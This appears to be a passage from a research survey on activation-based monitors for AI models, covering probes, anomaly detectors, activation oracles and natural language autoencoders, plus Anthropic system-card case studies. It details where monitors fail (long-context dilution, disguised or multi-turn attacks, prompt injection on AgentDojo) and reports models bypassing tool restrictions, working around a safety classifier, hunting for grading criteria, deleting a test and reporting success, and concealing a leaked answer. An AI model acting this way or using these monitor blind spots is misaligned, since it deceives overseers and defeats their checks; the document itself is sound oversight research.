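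The researchers then inserted harmful requests into prompts filled with software code, whose length approached the model's limit of about a million tokens. A linear probe that averages its scores over all tokens missed 99.13% of the requests. If a harmful request has 100 tokens that each score 10, and the other 899,900 tokens each score −1, the average is about −0.999, almost the same as for a prompt without the request.

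Another probe took the highest moving average of the same linear scores along the text, and it missed only 1.73%. Both probes used the same type of layer and linear scoring, so the earlier probe's averaging caused most of its misses.

However, taking the highest value gives a long harmless prompt many chances to set off an alarm, much as running many separate alarms does. The moving-average probe flagged 13.55% of the long harmless prompts and 75.41% of the harmless multi-turn security conversations. The table compares a language model that reads the text with several ways of combining values across tokens.

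| Monitor | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average | 99.13% | 0.5% | 63.32% | 47.56% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 1.73% | 13.55% | 5.41% | 14.15% |
| Attention | 87.88% | 0.0% | 35.91% | 43.39% |
| Attention, with long training prompts | 1.34% | 1.17% | 29.34% | 35.50% |
| Attention in ten-token windows, highest value | 3.03% | 1.23% | 26.25% | 42.46% |
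| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 6.06% | 0.7% | 13.51% | 20.65% |

Adding long prompts to the training data nearly eliminated the attention probe's misses on long attacks. Restricting attention to short windows worked almost as well without the extra training compute, and Kramár and colleagues used that design in their further experiments. Changing the training data or how the probe combines tokens was therefore enough for this problem.

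The results in the two right-hand columns are harder to explain. The chosen probe missed about a quarter of the attacks that unfold over several turns, even though its training data included such attacks. It also missed 42% of the disguised attacks, in which another model had rewritten the request as part of a story. The threshold accounts for some of these misses. When setting it, the researchers weighted false alarms on unrelated requests ten times as heavily as missed attacks, deliberately accepting more misses. Since every probe read the same layer, the comparison can't show whether a different layer would have helped.

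Random variation in training affected error less than the choice of design did. The researchers trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the version that did best on validation data. This lowered their weighted error by 0.008 on average compared with a typical version. The best design lowered it by 0.039 compared with the averaging linear probe. When a probe decided the clear cases and passed the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total, to a language model, the combination made fewer errors than either did alone. Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad coverage requires both a suitable design and varied training data, and that none of their methods solves the problem of attackers who adapt.

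### Unauthorized actions by agents

The studies so far concern questions and answers. In *The Agent Knew*, Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026) tested whether activations can predict that an AI agent is about to take an unauthorized action. They built pairs of tasks that differ in a single fact, such as whether a policy permits an agent to export some data, so that the same action is authorized in one version and unauthorized in the other.

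Their monitor averages linear scores from five layers. They tested it in new scenarios on four open models from different families, and compared it with two text monitors given the same moments. One was a classifier trained on the words the agent had read and written. The other was a language model with no special training, given the history and the agent's reasoning. All values in the table are AUROC.

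| What the monitor predicts, and when | Activations | Trained text classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation, after the agent reads the deciding fact | 0.580 | 0.546 | 0.551 |
| Violation, just before the action, against all other actions | 0.941 | 0.934 | 0.944 |
| Violation, just before the action, against the same action when authorized | 0.916 | 0.945 | 0.949 |
| False report, no pressure | 0.674 | 0.759 | 0.654 |
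| False report, agent told to keep permissions out of its reasoning | 0.809 | 0.777 | 0.652 |

The language model scored only about a third of the cases, so small differences between its results and the others may be misleading. Right after the agent read the deciding fact, monitoring activations worked slightly better than monitoring text, but no monitor was much better than guessing. Text monitors did better than activations while the agent was writing its plan. Just before the action, all three monitors did about equally well overall.

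Text monitors were better than activation monitors at distinguishing an unauthorized action from the same action taken with permission. The permission was written in the agent's context, so a text monitor could find it directly. The activation monitor did better when the agent was told to leave permissions out of its reasoning, but its lead over the trained text classifier was small enough to be chance. It used only about a hundred-millionth of the computation that the agent used for a turn, so an operator can run it on every action.

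Fayyazi and colleagues set their monitor's threshold to flag 10% of authorized critical actions in the development data, much looser than the 1% used in several other studies. On new scenarios, the monitor flagged 84–98% of violations and 7–14% of authorized critical actions, depending on the model. On types of task missing from its training, such as a new kind of access request, its AUROC fell to 0.81.

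The researchers also used the monitor to prevent violations. They restarted tasks just before the point where the agent had broken a rule. On the first alarm they altered the agent's activations, and on later alarms they asked an approver. The share of these tasks with a violation fell from 70% to 9% for Gemma-4, but only from 78% to 60% for gpt-oss. Since the monitor flagged most violations in every model, the weak result for gpt-oss is probably due more to the intervention than to missed detections.

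The monitor's clearest failure was on AgentDojo, a prompt injection benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the data an agent reads. When a hidden instruction included the user's name, the agents treated it as a real request and the monitor raised no alarm. Fayyazi and colleagues argue that the monitor detects an agent's belief that an action is unauthorized, and these agents apparently believed they had permission.

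They then refitted the monitor on 29 AgentDojo tasks. On held-out data, it separated agents that followed an injected instruction from those that didn't, with an AUROC between 0.92 and 0.98. The activations had therefore contained a usable signal, but the original training data had led the monitor to read a different property. On 68 other AgentDojo tasks, acting on the new alarms reduced the rate of successful attacks from 11.7% to 5.7% for Gemma-4 and from 28.5% to 17.5% for gpt-oss. But the refit required examples of the new attack, and the researchers did not test whether it works on injections outside AgentDojo.

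## Monitors that read more without choosing features first

Fayyazi and colleagues could repair their monitor on AgentDojo because they had examples of the new attack. No one has examples of an attack that hasn't happened yet, so researchers have built monitors that don't start from a chosen feature. Anomaly detectors learn what normal activations look like and flag whatever differs. Learned readers take in activations from many layers and tokens, and training determines which ones matter. A third group of tools translates activations into ordinary language. All three still depend on someone's choices, such as which data count as normal or which layer gets translated, but these choices are harder to notice.

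### Measuring distance from normal

Many anomaly detectors use the Mahalanobis distance, which takes into account how much activations usually vary and how they vary together:

D(h) = √( (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ) )

Here μ is the average activation vector on trusted data. Σ is the covariance matrix, which records the variance of each activation and how each pair varies together.

Suppose a layer has only two activations, x and y. On trusted data both have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.8, so they usually rise and fall together. The formula becomes

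D² = (x² − 1.6xy + y²) / 0.36

The point (1.5, 1.5) has a D² of 2.5 and a D of about 1.6, while (1.5, −1.5) has a D² of 22.5 and a D of about 4.7. The two points are equally far from the mean in ordinary distance, and neither has an extreme x or y value. The second point is unusual because x is high while y is low. If the trusted data follow a bell curve, 29% of normal points have a D at least as large as the first point's, but only about one in 77,000 has a D at least as large as the second's. A detector can flag the second point even if nobody knows what that combination means.

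This works less well with thousands of activations. If a layer has width 4,096 and its normal activations follow a bell curve in every direction, D² averages 4,096 on normal inputs, with a standard deviation of about 91. An unsafe process that shifts the activations by five standard deviations along one direction adds only about 25 to D², which gives an AUROC of about 0.58. A linear probe pointing in that direction would score above 0.999. The anomaly detector covers all directions, but ordinary variation in the other 4,095 hides the change.

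Σ is also hard to estimate, because the estimate has no inverse unless there are more trusted examples than activations. Developers can get around this by keeping only the directions in which the trusted data vary most, which also reduces noise. But then the monitor can't detect a change outside those directions, and developers are again choosing what to monitor.

### Box monitors for image classifiers

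Engineers tried simpler versions of this idea on image networks. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka recorded which neurons in a layer were active and which were at zero on known images. Their monitor accepted a new image if its pattern was close to a stored one. *Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) stored ranges of values instead. In its worked example, four training images of one class produce the activation pairs (0.30, 0.45), (0.38, 0.51), (0.40, 0.48) and (0.52, 0.48). The smallest box around them runs from 0.30 to 0.52 for the first value and from 0.45 to 0.51 for the second. If the network later assigns an image to that class and the image's activations fall outside the box, the monitor raises a warning.

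A box ignores how activations vary together. In the earlier two-activation example, a box from −2 to 2 for each activation would accept (1.5, −1.5). To reduce this problem, Henzinger and colleagues group the training points into clusters and draw a separate box around each one.

The monitor never flags an image from its own training data, and more training data can only enlarge the boxes. If the trusted data includes an unsafe example, the monitor therefore treats that example as normal from then on. The monitor also misses new kinds of objects whose activations fall inside a box, so Henzinger and colleagues suggest running another detection method in parallel.

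They monitored layers near the output because they assumed that images of one class produce similar activations there. On handwritten digits, they compared all combinations of the last three hidden layers. Adding layers produced extra warnings, most of which were correct. When the network had learned only a few of the ten digits, the layers together caught more new digits than any single layer. When it had learned most of the digits, the last layer was enough. The check took less than a millisecond per image, even with several layers. The pattern monitor of Cheng and colleagues ran out of memory on a layer with 84 neurons.

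*Gaussian-Based and Outside-the-Box Runtime Monitoring Join Forces* (Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a monitor needs every neuron in a layer. The network classified photographs of everyday objects, and each monitor was set to flag 10% of the images the network classified correctly. With all neurons in the last hidden layer, the monitor caught 21.7% of the ordinary images the network got wrong. With only the quarter of neurons that most influenced the output, it caught 19.6%. Across eleven kinds of misclassified input, the average share caught fell from 23.4% to 21.1%.

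The loss is small, but recall had little room to fall, since flagging images at random would have caught 10%. Some of the difference is probably also noise, because monitoring 75% of the neurons gave an average recall of 18.7%, worse than monitoring 25%. The experiment shows that a weak monitor stayed about equally weak with fewer neurons, but not that a good monitor could do without most of them.

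### Anomaly detection in language models

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, gave the method a harder test. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer correctly when the prompt named one of 16 "Alice-like" characters and to use a faulty rule when it named one of 16 "Bob-like" ones. They trained the detectors only on easy questions with Alice-like names, then tested how well the detectors separated the two groups on hard questions with names not used in training. The table shows the average and best AUROC across detectors for five of the ten tasks.

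| Task | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama, average | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 1.000 | 0.932 | 1.000 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.987 | 0.494 | 0.581 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.804 | 0.952 | 0.524 | 0.583 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.736 | 0.957 | 0.529 | 0.558 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.488 | 0.760 | 0.528 | 0.741 |

No detector worked on all models and tasks. On the hemisphere and sentence tasks, Llama had not learned to behave differently for the two groups, so the detectors had nothing to find. It had learned to do so for populations and sentiment, but the detectors still did badly. The population data was accidentally flawed, because the correct answer was "true" for the easy questions and "false" for the hard ones. Sentiment is therefore the clearest failure, with average scores near chance for both models.

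The "best" columns overstate the performance a developer can expect, because picking the best detector and layer for a task requires labelled anomalies, which anomaly detection is supposed to make unnecessary. Averaged over tasks, the Mahalanobis detector scored 0.816 on Mistral and 0.741 on Llama.

Combining layers often helped. One detector, the local outlier factor, checks whether a point lies in a much emptier region than its nearest neighbours do. On addition in Mistral, its score averaged 0.855 across individual layers and rose to 0.999 when Johnston and colleagues combined them. On hemispheres, the score rose from 0.732 to 0.846.

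Using several kinds of detector helped less. Across tasks and layers, the Mahalanobis detector's scores had a correlation of 0.97 with those of the local outlier factor and 0.99 with those of a detector that counts sparse-autoencoder features never active on trusted data. These methods mostly succeed and fail on the same tasks. Detectors based on attribution, which estimates how changing parts of the model would alter its answer, had a correlation of only 0.60 with the Mahalanobis detector. But simply adding attribution to activations did not improve the results.

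### Why unusual is not the same as unsafe

In an earlier version of the quirky data, every normal prompt named Alice and every anomalous one named Bob. Mistral's detector generally scored higher on that version, apparently because an unfamiliar name is unusual in itself. With the longer list of names, its scores fell or stayed the same on all but one task.

The detectors also flagged many harmless answers. The faulty rule sometimes gives the right answer, and on those questions the Mahalanobis detector for Mistral scored 0.828, compared with 0.790 on questions where the rule gives a wrong answer. These alarms would be useful to a developer looking for faulty reasoning, since the same rule will fail elsewhere, but an operator who only wants to stop wrong answers would count them as false alarms.

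Users constantly produce unusual inputs, for example by writing in a rare language or asking about software released last week. An anomaly detector cannot distinguish the dangerous ones from the harmless ones. Developers can add the harmless cases to the trusted data, but this widens what counts as normal, so the detector may miss some unsafe cases.

Harm can also look normal inside the model. An agent that copies customer records to the wrong server may process the task much like a routine backup. The trusted data may also already contain the problem, because developers usually judge a conversation's safety by reading its text. If the model was flattering users in those conversations, the baseline includes flattery, and an unusually candid reply is more likely to set off the alarm. Johnston and colleagues conclude that these methods may be useful where the stakes are low, but that high-stakes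 uses probably need better detectors and more realistic tests.

### Readers trained on whole activation tensors

If developers have labelled examples of a behaviour, they can train a monitor to learn which layers and tokens to use. The all-layer probe on Claude Sonnet 4 did this for layers with a simple linear rule. *Detecting LLM Misbehaviors from the Inside Out*, by Fabrizio and Guy, describes ACT-ViT, a hallucination detector that uses a more flexible network and reads many tokens together. ACT-ViT arranges the activations from an answer in a three-dimensional block of layers, tokens and activation vector entries. It treats this block as an image, with layers and tokens as the height and width and the vector entries as the colours. A vision transformer, a network designed for images, then looks for patterns across the block.

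Language models differ in width, so a separate linear adapter first compresses each model's activation vectors to a smaller common size. This lets one vision transformer learn from several models. Fabrizio and Guy tested it on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using questions about films, general knowledge and other topics. They report that it outperformed ordinary probes on these models, and also on a new language model for which they trained only a new adapter.

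The design still discards information before the main network reads it. The adapter drops most of the numbers in each vector, and training keeps those that help with the labelled task. ACT-ViT also reduces the tokens to a fixed number, 100 by default, by keeping only the highest value in each group. If an activation is 0.2 at one token and 3.0 at the next token in the same group, the network receives only the 3.0. It would receive the same number if the first value were −3.0.

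A later test suggests that this reduction does little harm on short answers. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (2026) compared 20 tokens with 100 on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Using 100 tokens raised AUROC from 0.854 to 0.857 on one set of questions and from 0.828 to 0.841 on another, but took five times the storage. These gains are no larger than the variation between training runs. The paper's new method outperformed ACT-ViT at both settings. The comparison is weak evidence about long conversations, where 100 slots might have to represent tens of thousands of tokens.

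*Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (2025) presents another detector trained on the whole residual stream. Useful evidence also lies outside the stream. *Neural Message-Passing on Attention Graphs for Hallucination Detection* (2025) treats the tokens of a conversation as nodes in a graph and connects two of them when one attends strongly enough to the other. A version that used only these attention weights beat every single-layer activation probe in the comparison. However, exporting attention weights takes a lot of resources, as described earlier.

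These readers require fewer decisions than a probe does about where in the network to look, but just as many labels. The detectors above were trained only to detect hallucination, so their training gives no reason to expect them to flag sabotage that involves no factual error.

### Reusing the model's own stored computation

Another kind of learned reader uses the keys and values that the model already stores, so no activations need to be exported. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, add a question for the monitor to the end of a finished conversation, such as whether the answer would have changed without a user's hint. The monitor is the same model with small trained additions to its weights, and it answers yes or no.

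The additions are LoRA adapters, pairs of small matrices that change the effect of a large one. For each adapted weight matrix W, the calculation becomes

h′ = (W + m(α/R)BA)h

Here h is the vector entering that part of the model, B and A are the trained matrices, R is their rank and α sets their strength. The switch m is 0 during the conversation and 1 after a special marker token. This version is called activated LoRA, or aLoRA. The stored keys and values stay as the original model computed them, and the monitor's attention heads can read them at every layer and position, including results from the upper layers that a probe at layer 40 does not receive.

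A synthetic test confirmed that the monitor can read information missing from the text. The researchers added a random vector, or its negative, to the activations at one layer while the model answered. The text did not reveal which one they had added, but trained monitors could identify it.

They then tested how much a monitor gains from using the model's activations during the original run rather than its activations when it reads a similar transcript later. Four models judged whether people in online anecdotes were in the wrong, and a user's hint favoured one answer. The monitor had to predict whether the hint had changed the model's answer. The researchers trained one monitor on the original run and others on three altered versions: one paraphrased the request, one kept the exact words but put the whole conversation inside a single user message, and one added an opening instruction that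 called the transcript a replay. The table gives AUROC.

| Evidence used | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma-4-12B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own answer to the question, no training | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Confidence in the original answer | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Monitor, paraphrased request | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Monitor, single message | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
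| Monitor, added instruction | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Monitor, original run | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

The original run always gave the best average, but it beat the strongest altered version by at most 0.014. A single number from the original run, the model's relative confidence in the hinted answer, did nearly as well as the monitor.

The lead was often larger for requests where paraphrasing changed whether the hint had made a difference. On these requests, the AUROC of the confidence measure was as much as 0.275 lower than on others. The monitor on the original run also did worse on them, but it had the highest average for all four models. The benefit of using the original computation may therefore come mostly from a minority of cases, which an overall average hides.

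These results suggest that rerunning the model on a conversation recreates most of what the monitor needs. Oldfield and colleagues rebuilt the stored keys and values this way in their experiments, and it worked about as well as using the live ones. The results don't show that reading activations is pointless, because the altered versions also gave the monitor access to the model's activations. The task had only two possible answers, written reasoning was turned off, and the hint was visible in every transcript. A process that leaves no mark in the text might give the original run a larger advantage, as the random vector did.

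A monitor of this kind covers almost every location in the model, but it has learned from labelled cases to answer one question. Developers who want to detect something else need a new question and usually new labels.

### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model that accepts activations as part of its input and answers questions about them in words. Unlike an aLoRA monitor, it is meant to handle questions that were not in its training. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built theirs from the same models they wanted to examine. They put placeholder tokens in the oracle's prompt and added one activation vector v to the residual stream at each of them:

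h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The formula rescales v to the length of h, the oracle's own activation at that position, so the oracle receives the direction of v but not its length. It can't distinguish between two activations that point the same way, even if one is twice as long as the other.

The oracle was trained on about a million examples. In some, it answered questions about hidden instructions that a model had received. In others, it answered yes-or-no questions about a text, and in the rest it predicted the words before or after the activations. Training used activations from layers at 25%, 50% and 75% of the model's depth, but the main tests used only the middle layer. Training took 90 GPU-hours for a model with 70 billion parameters.

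Oracles are hard to evaluate partly because they might reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and then answer from that text, a problem known as text inversion (*Building Better Activation Oracles*, 2026). Karvonen and colleagues reduced this problem by testing models with secrets that never appear in the text. They trained the oracle on the original model and then applied it to copies that had been trained further.

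In one test, the copies hinted at a secret word but never said it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best other method that used internals. In another, the models followed an encoded instruction without revealing it, and the oracle identified the instruction in 59% of cases, compared with 52%. In a third, the models had learned invented facts about fictional people. Given only a name, oracles for the open models correctly answered about 14% of questions about details such as the person's favourite food, up from about 5% before training. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%.

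These are good results for a tool that received no training on the secrets, but they would be poor recall for a safety monitor. The oracle missed the secret word about four times out of five. It also rarely expresses uncertainty, and Karvonen and colleagues warn that it often answers when its confidence is low. The oracle never has to reconstruct the activation, so nobody can say how much of the activation an answer accounts for. As a partial solution, *Building Better Activation Oracles* proposes better conversation data and feeding in several layers and positions at once.

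An oracle also needs someone to ask the right question. Asking a question is easier than collecting a labelled training set, but the question can suggest an answer. If an auditor asks whether a model thinks its user is Russian, the oracle's confident "yes" may be only a plausible guess.

### Natural Language Autoencoders

Anthropic's Natural Language Autoencoders (NLAs) describe activations without needing a question or a label. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a model together. One, the verbalizer, receives an activation and writes a description of it. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains that researchers can check whether a description carries enough information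 to recover the original activation, though they can't check the description directly because nobody knows what the activation encodes.

They measure this with

share explained = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where ĥ is the rebuilt activation and h̄ is the average one. A description with no useful information would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The NLAs for three Claude models reached between 0.6 and 0.8, so 20% to 40% of the variance was missing from the descriptions. This is after rescaling all activations to the same length, so NLAs discard length too.

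The score is an imperfect guide to what a description omits. Among the three models, Claude Opus 4.6's descriptions explained the smallest share of the variance but did best on four of five tests of whether descriptions contained known information. As with dictionaries, a description could account for most of the variance and still leave out the part that influences the model's answers. A model may also represent things it can't put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a backdoor whose trigger other tools can detect but the model can't describe.

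The strongest argument for NLAs is that they have revealed things nobody was looking for. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case, the NLA's descriptions showed the model treating the user as a Russian speaker well before it wrote any Russian, and before the text gave any plausible clue. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they later found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the response.

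They also changed the model's behaviour by editing descriptions. While Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet, the description of its activations suggested that it planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers replaced the rabbit-related words with mouse-related ones, converted both versions of the description back into activations and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then switched to the new rhyme about half the time. This supports that description but doesn't show that others are accurate.

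Descriptions often contain false statements. One description of a text about Korean historical records named a specific source that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about general themes were more reliable than details, and that statements repeated over several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Removing true statements harmed the reconstruction more than removing false ones, but this pattern was too noisy to use for checking individual statements. All these checks concern statements about the text that the model read, and there is usually no record for checking statements about what the model was thinking.

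### Choosing a layer and tokens for an NLA

An NLA reads one activation at one layer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a layer two-thirds of the way through the model for most of their tests, but using it in one audit would have hidden the main finding. In that audit, they examined a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a concealed aim of exploiting known errors in the system that scored its answers during training. An NLA just before the middle of the model produced descriptions that mentioned these errors. One at the two-thirds layer described some of the resulting habits but not the aim behind them. The researchers chose the earlier layer because previous work had found a relevant feature there, and auditors of an unfamiliar model wouldn't have that information.

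An automated auditor using the NLA on the earlier layer could identify the model's underlying aim without access to its training data. Sparse autoencoders trained on similar general data didn't reliably help the auditor do this. The NLA did not significantly increase the number of separate bad habits the auditor found.

The researchers also used NLAs to look for evaluation awareness, a model's suspicion that it is being tested. They read NLA descriptions for 50 random tokens in each response and flagged the response if any description mentioned a test. They flagged more than 5% of responses in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the models never mentioned a test in writing. They also flagged two of 50 ordinary coding conversations, both about designing evaluations.

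In an evaluation that tempts the model to blackmail someone, though, the NLA found less awareness than the written responses contained, probably because it sampled only 50 tokens from responses with thousands. If awareness showed up at 20 tokens out of 4,000, a random sample of 50 would include at least one of them only about 22% of the time. But even tokens right beside the written suspicion had descriptions that didn't mention it, so reading more tokens might not have solved the problem.

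Reading every token also takes a lot of compute. Each description takes about 500 tokens to write, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover a transcript of more than about 10,000 tokens. The main stage of training for a 27-billion-parameter model took a day and a half on 16 GPUs.

To answer specific questions, the researchers converted some NLAs into activation oracles. Rewording a question raised or lowered the oracles' scores by about 10%, and some answers were made up but stated confidently. The training recipe was simple, so a better one might produce more stable oracles. A simpler form of preparatory training often worked about as well as starting from an NLA.

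### Prior knowledge, location and cost

The table compares the approaches. The resource requirement listed for the Mahalanobis detector is for the earlier example model, which has 80 layers and a width of 8,192.

| Approach | What developers must supply | What it reads | Added computation | Known misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis detector | Trusted examples | Chosen layers | About 0.1% of the model's own per layer, if run on every token | Harm that looks normal; small changes in few directions |
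| ACT-ViT | Labelled answers | All layers; tokens reduced to a fixed number | One pass of a separate network per answer | Behaviours without labels |
| aLoRA monitor | A question and labelled cases | Stored keys and values at all layers and positions | About the same as processing the question's tokens | Behaviours outside its question |
| Activation oracle | A question | Usually one layer, at chosen positions | A short generated answer per question | Most secret words in one test; length of activations |
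| NLA | No question or labels | One activation at one layer | About 500 generated tokens per activation | 20–40% of variance; anything absent from the chosen layer or tokens |

The studies used different tasks and measures, so their scores don't show which approach has the best recall. The approaches that need the least prior knowledge about the danger, anomaly detectors and NLAs, have clear weaknesses as alarms. Anomaly detectors need little enough compute to run on all traffic, but they can't distinguish a new danger from a new topic. NLAs produce text that a reader can interpret, but they need much more compute. If a service handles a million conversations a day with 1,000 tokens each, describing one activation from each conversation would take 500 million generated tokens, half as many as the conversations contain.

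NLAs are therefore better suited to audits and small samples. Like dictionaries, they could help developers discover suspicious properties. A low-compute probe or an aLoRA monitor could then detect those properties in all traffic. An anomaly detector could help choose the sample, although it would tend to miss harm that looks normal.

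## What developers watch and what they report

The studies in the last few sections mostly name the layers they read and measure what they miss. A company that monitors its own models also has to decide how much of this information to publish. Anthropic describes its practice in system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models. Anthropic still presented sparse-autoencoder features and activation oracles as methods it was experimenting with in the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6. By April, it had used sparse-autoencoder features to monitor a model's training on a large scale.

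### One layer of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) gives the clearest account of which part of a model the company monitors. Because of the model's hacking abilities, Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations, for defensive cybersecurity.

The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on a single layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. They used a snapshot from post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and ran their analyses on several early versions of the model. An autoencoder trained on one version may describe another less well. They also found that a feature's effect on behaviour often changed during post-training, so a feature can keep its label while its role changes.

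To choose features, the researchers started with a list of concepts that included reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended), unsafe behaviour, deception, evaluation awareness and distress. An automated pipeline built contrastive pairs for these concepts and used them to find the matching dictionary features. The researchers then added features that had stood out in individual transcripts, so some of the tracked features came from cases that had already attracted attention. Anthropic doesn't say how many features it tracked.

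The researchers periodically sampled transcripts from post-training and recorded each feature's highest activation in each transcript. They flagged a transcript if this value was in the 99th percentile relative to a calibration set. A Claude-based pipeline then grouped the flagged transcripts and removed groups in which a feature had fired for an uninteresting reason, such as the model reading about deception or writing fiction about it. After another filter for notable behaviour, people reviewed the most concerning groups.

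A reading above the 99th-percentile threshold is unusual but not necessarily a sign of harm. Each feature flags about 1% of transcripts that resemble the calibration set, whether or not they are harmful. With 50 independent features, about 39% of such transcripts would have at least one flag. Long transcripts also have more chances to set off an alarm, as they did with the Gemini probes that took the highest score. The later filters therefore largely determine what a person sees, and Anthropic gives no error rate for them. If the Claude pipeline filters mainly on the text, it could discard a transcript in which only the activations show a problem.

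The researchers sometimes fixed training problems that they found through monitoring, but they never used feature activations as a direct training signal. Doing so could have made the monitor less reliable.

### What the monitoring found

Anthropic describes three flagged episodes and says there were many more. In one, the model searched the file system for information on how its task would be scored, and eventually found the grading criteria. A feature labelled "strategic manipulation" fired during the search. In another, the model had a web browser task, decided its tools were inadequate and used an application launcher to run system commands. Features for stealthy investigation and bypassing security were active. In the third, a bug had left the model without a tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead, while a feature for guilt over wrongdoing fired.

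The transcripts showed the model's commands in all three episodes, so a careful reader could have found them without looking at activations. The features helped by picking these transcripts out of a large collection, which is useful when nobody can read everything. However, the examples don't show how many similar episodes the features missed.

Another episode shows that a feature's label can imply more than the feature tracks. A safety classifier stopped the model from writing a dangerous permission setting into a script. The model then planned to leave a place where the user could add the setting. Features for evasion and secrecy fired, although the text mentioned neither. Descriptions from a Natural Language Autoencoder's verbalizer suggested that the model considered the workaround legitimate. Anthropic concludes that the features tracked the model getting around a check, but not any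 belief that this was wrong.

Even a correctly labelled feature may not indicate what the model will do next. In one episode, the model was searching for login credentials when researchers strengthened a feature for unsafe and risky code. This usually made the model less likely to continue the search, often because it refused outright. Weakening the feature also reduced the search, because the model pursued the task by ordinary means instead. In some other settings, moderate strengthening increased the misconduct and further strengthening led to refusal. An alarm on such a feature could therefore flag a model that is about to refuse as well as one that is about to misbehave.

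Some signals that preceded destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission, would be easy to leave off a list of dangers. Before these actions, vectors for positive emotions were more active than before comparable harmless steps, and vectors for negative emotions and careful thinking were less active. Adding vectors for "peaceful" or "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of these analyses, reports that the positive-emotion readings rose from 0.25 to 0.6 standard deviations above the comparison cases over the five actions before a destructive one. If both groups follow bell curves with the same spread, a difference of 0.6 gives an AUROC of only about 0.66. The signal gives some evidence about the causes of these actions, but it is too weak to use as an alarm on its own.

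Anthropic also treats inactive features as evidence. The model had been told not to read certain database records containing the answer to its task. While fixing an unrelated problem, it wrote a search that was too broad and returned the answer. It submitted the leaked value and widened the stated margin of error so that the result wouldn't look suspicious. No concerning features were active when it wrote the search, which Anthropic takes as a sign that the leak was accidental. Features for cheating and possessing privileged information were strongly active once the answer appeared.

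The lack of a signal here is stronger evidence than usual, because the same monitor responded to closely related behaviour moments later. But it doesn't show that the monitor would have detected an intention to find the answer. The model could have represented that intention in features the researchers weren't tracking, or in a layer they weren't reading.

### A property the dictionary did not show

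The Mythos Preview analysis also contains an example of a possible gap in feature coverage. The model had to make five failing tests pass without changing any test files. Its fix broke another test, so it deleted that test's file and reported success without mentioning the deletion. Its instructions referred to a reward for passing tests, but it never wrote about being graded.

The verbalizer's descriptions mentioned a grader at about 10% of tokens, and some described worry about a penalty for deleting tests. The sparse autoencoder had active features for knowingly breaking rules and for harmful or illegal actions, but the researchers found none for awareness of a grader. They were inclined to trust the descriptions because the grader came up at so many tokens, and they suspected that the autoencoder's dictionary was too small to have learned the feature.

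The dictionary was not small by published standards. *White-Box Interpretability* quotes feature numbers as high as 1,655,515 from the card's figures. If the features are numbered in order, the dictionary had at least 1.6 million. But its size may not explain the gap. Anthropic doesn't name the layer the verbalizer read, so the two tools may have read different layers. The verbalizer can also invent details, and the researchers didn't test whether awareness of a grader affected the model's behavior in this case.

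Two months later, Anthropic studied grader awareness in more depth in its June *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are one model released with two sets of safeguards. The researchers studied a different version of that model. They used a Natural Language Autoencoder to describe 50 random tokens from each coding transcript in a set, then checked the descriptions for awareness of a grader. Awareness was more common in training environments that they had classified as open to "grader hacking", where a model can raise its reward by exploiting the model that grades it. Probes built from contrastive prompts also gave higher readings on those environments.

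Sparse autoencoders again failed to measure the concept. Anthropic suggests that the dictionaries may lack the features, or that its procedure for interpreting features may be inadequate. If the features are missing, developers would need different training data for the dictionary. If the interpretation is inadequate, the feature may already exist under an unhelpful label, and better labelling would be enough. Anthropic relates both problems to the concept being complex and made up of several simpler ones, which a list of single features handles badly.

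When the researchers suppressed the vectors for grader awareness, the model less often announced that it was following instructions or flagged minor decisions as judgement calls, and its behaviour earned less reward. The effects were mainly on presentation, and the researchers saw no egregious increase in misaligned tendencies. Still, a developer relying only on these dictionaries would have missed a signal that helped determine the model's reward. A text monitor on the model's written reasoning flagged far fewer episodes than the autoencoder did.

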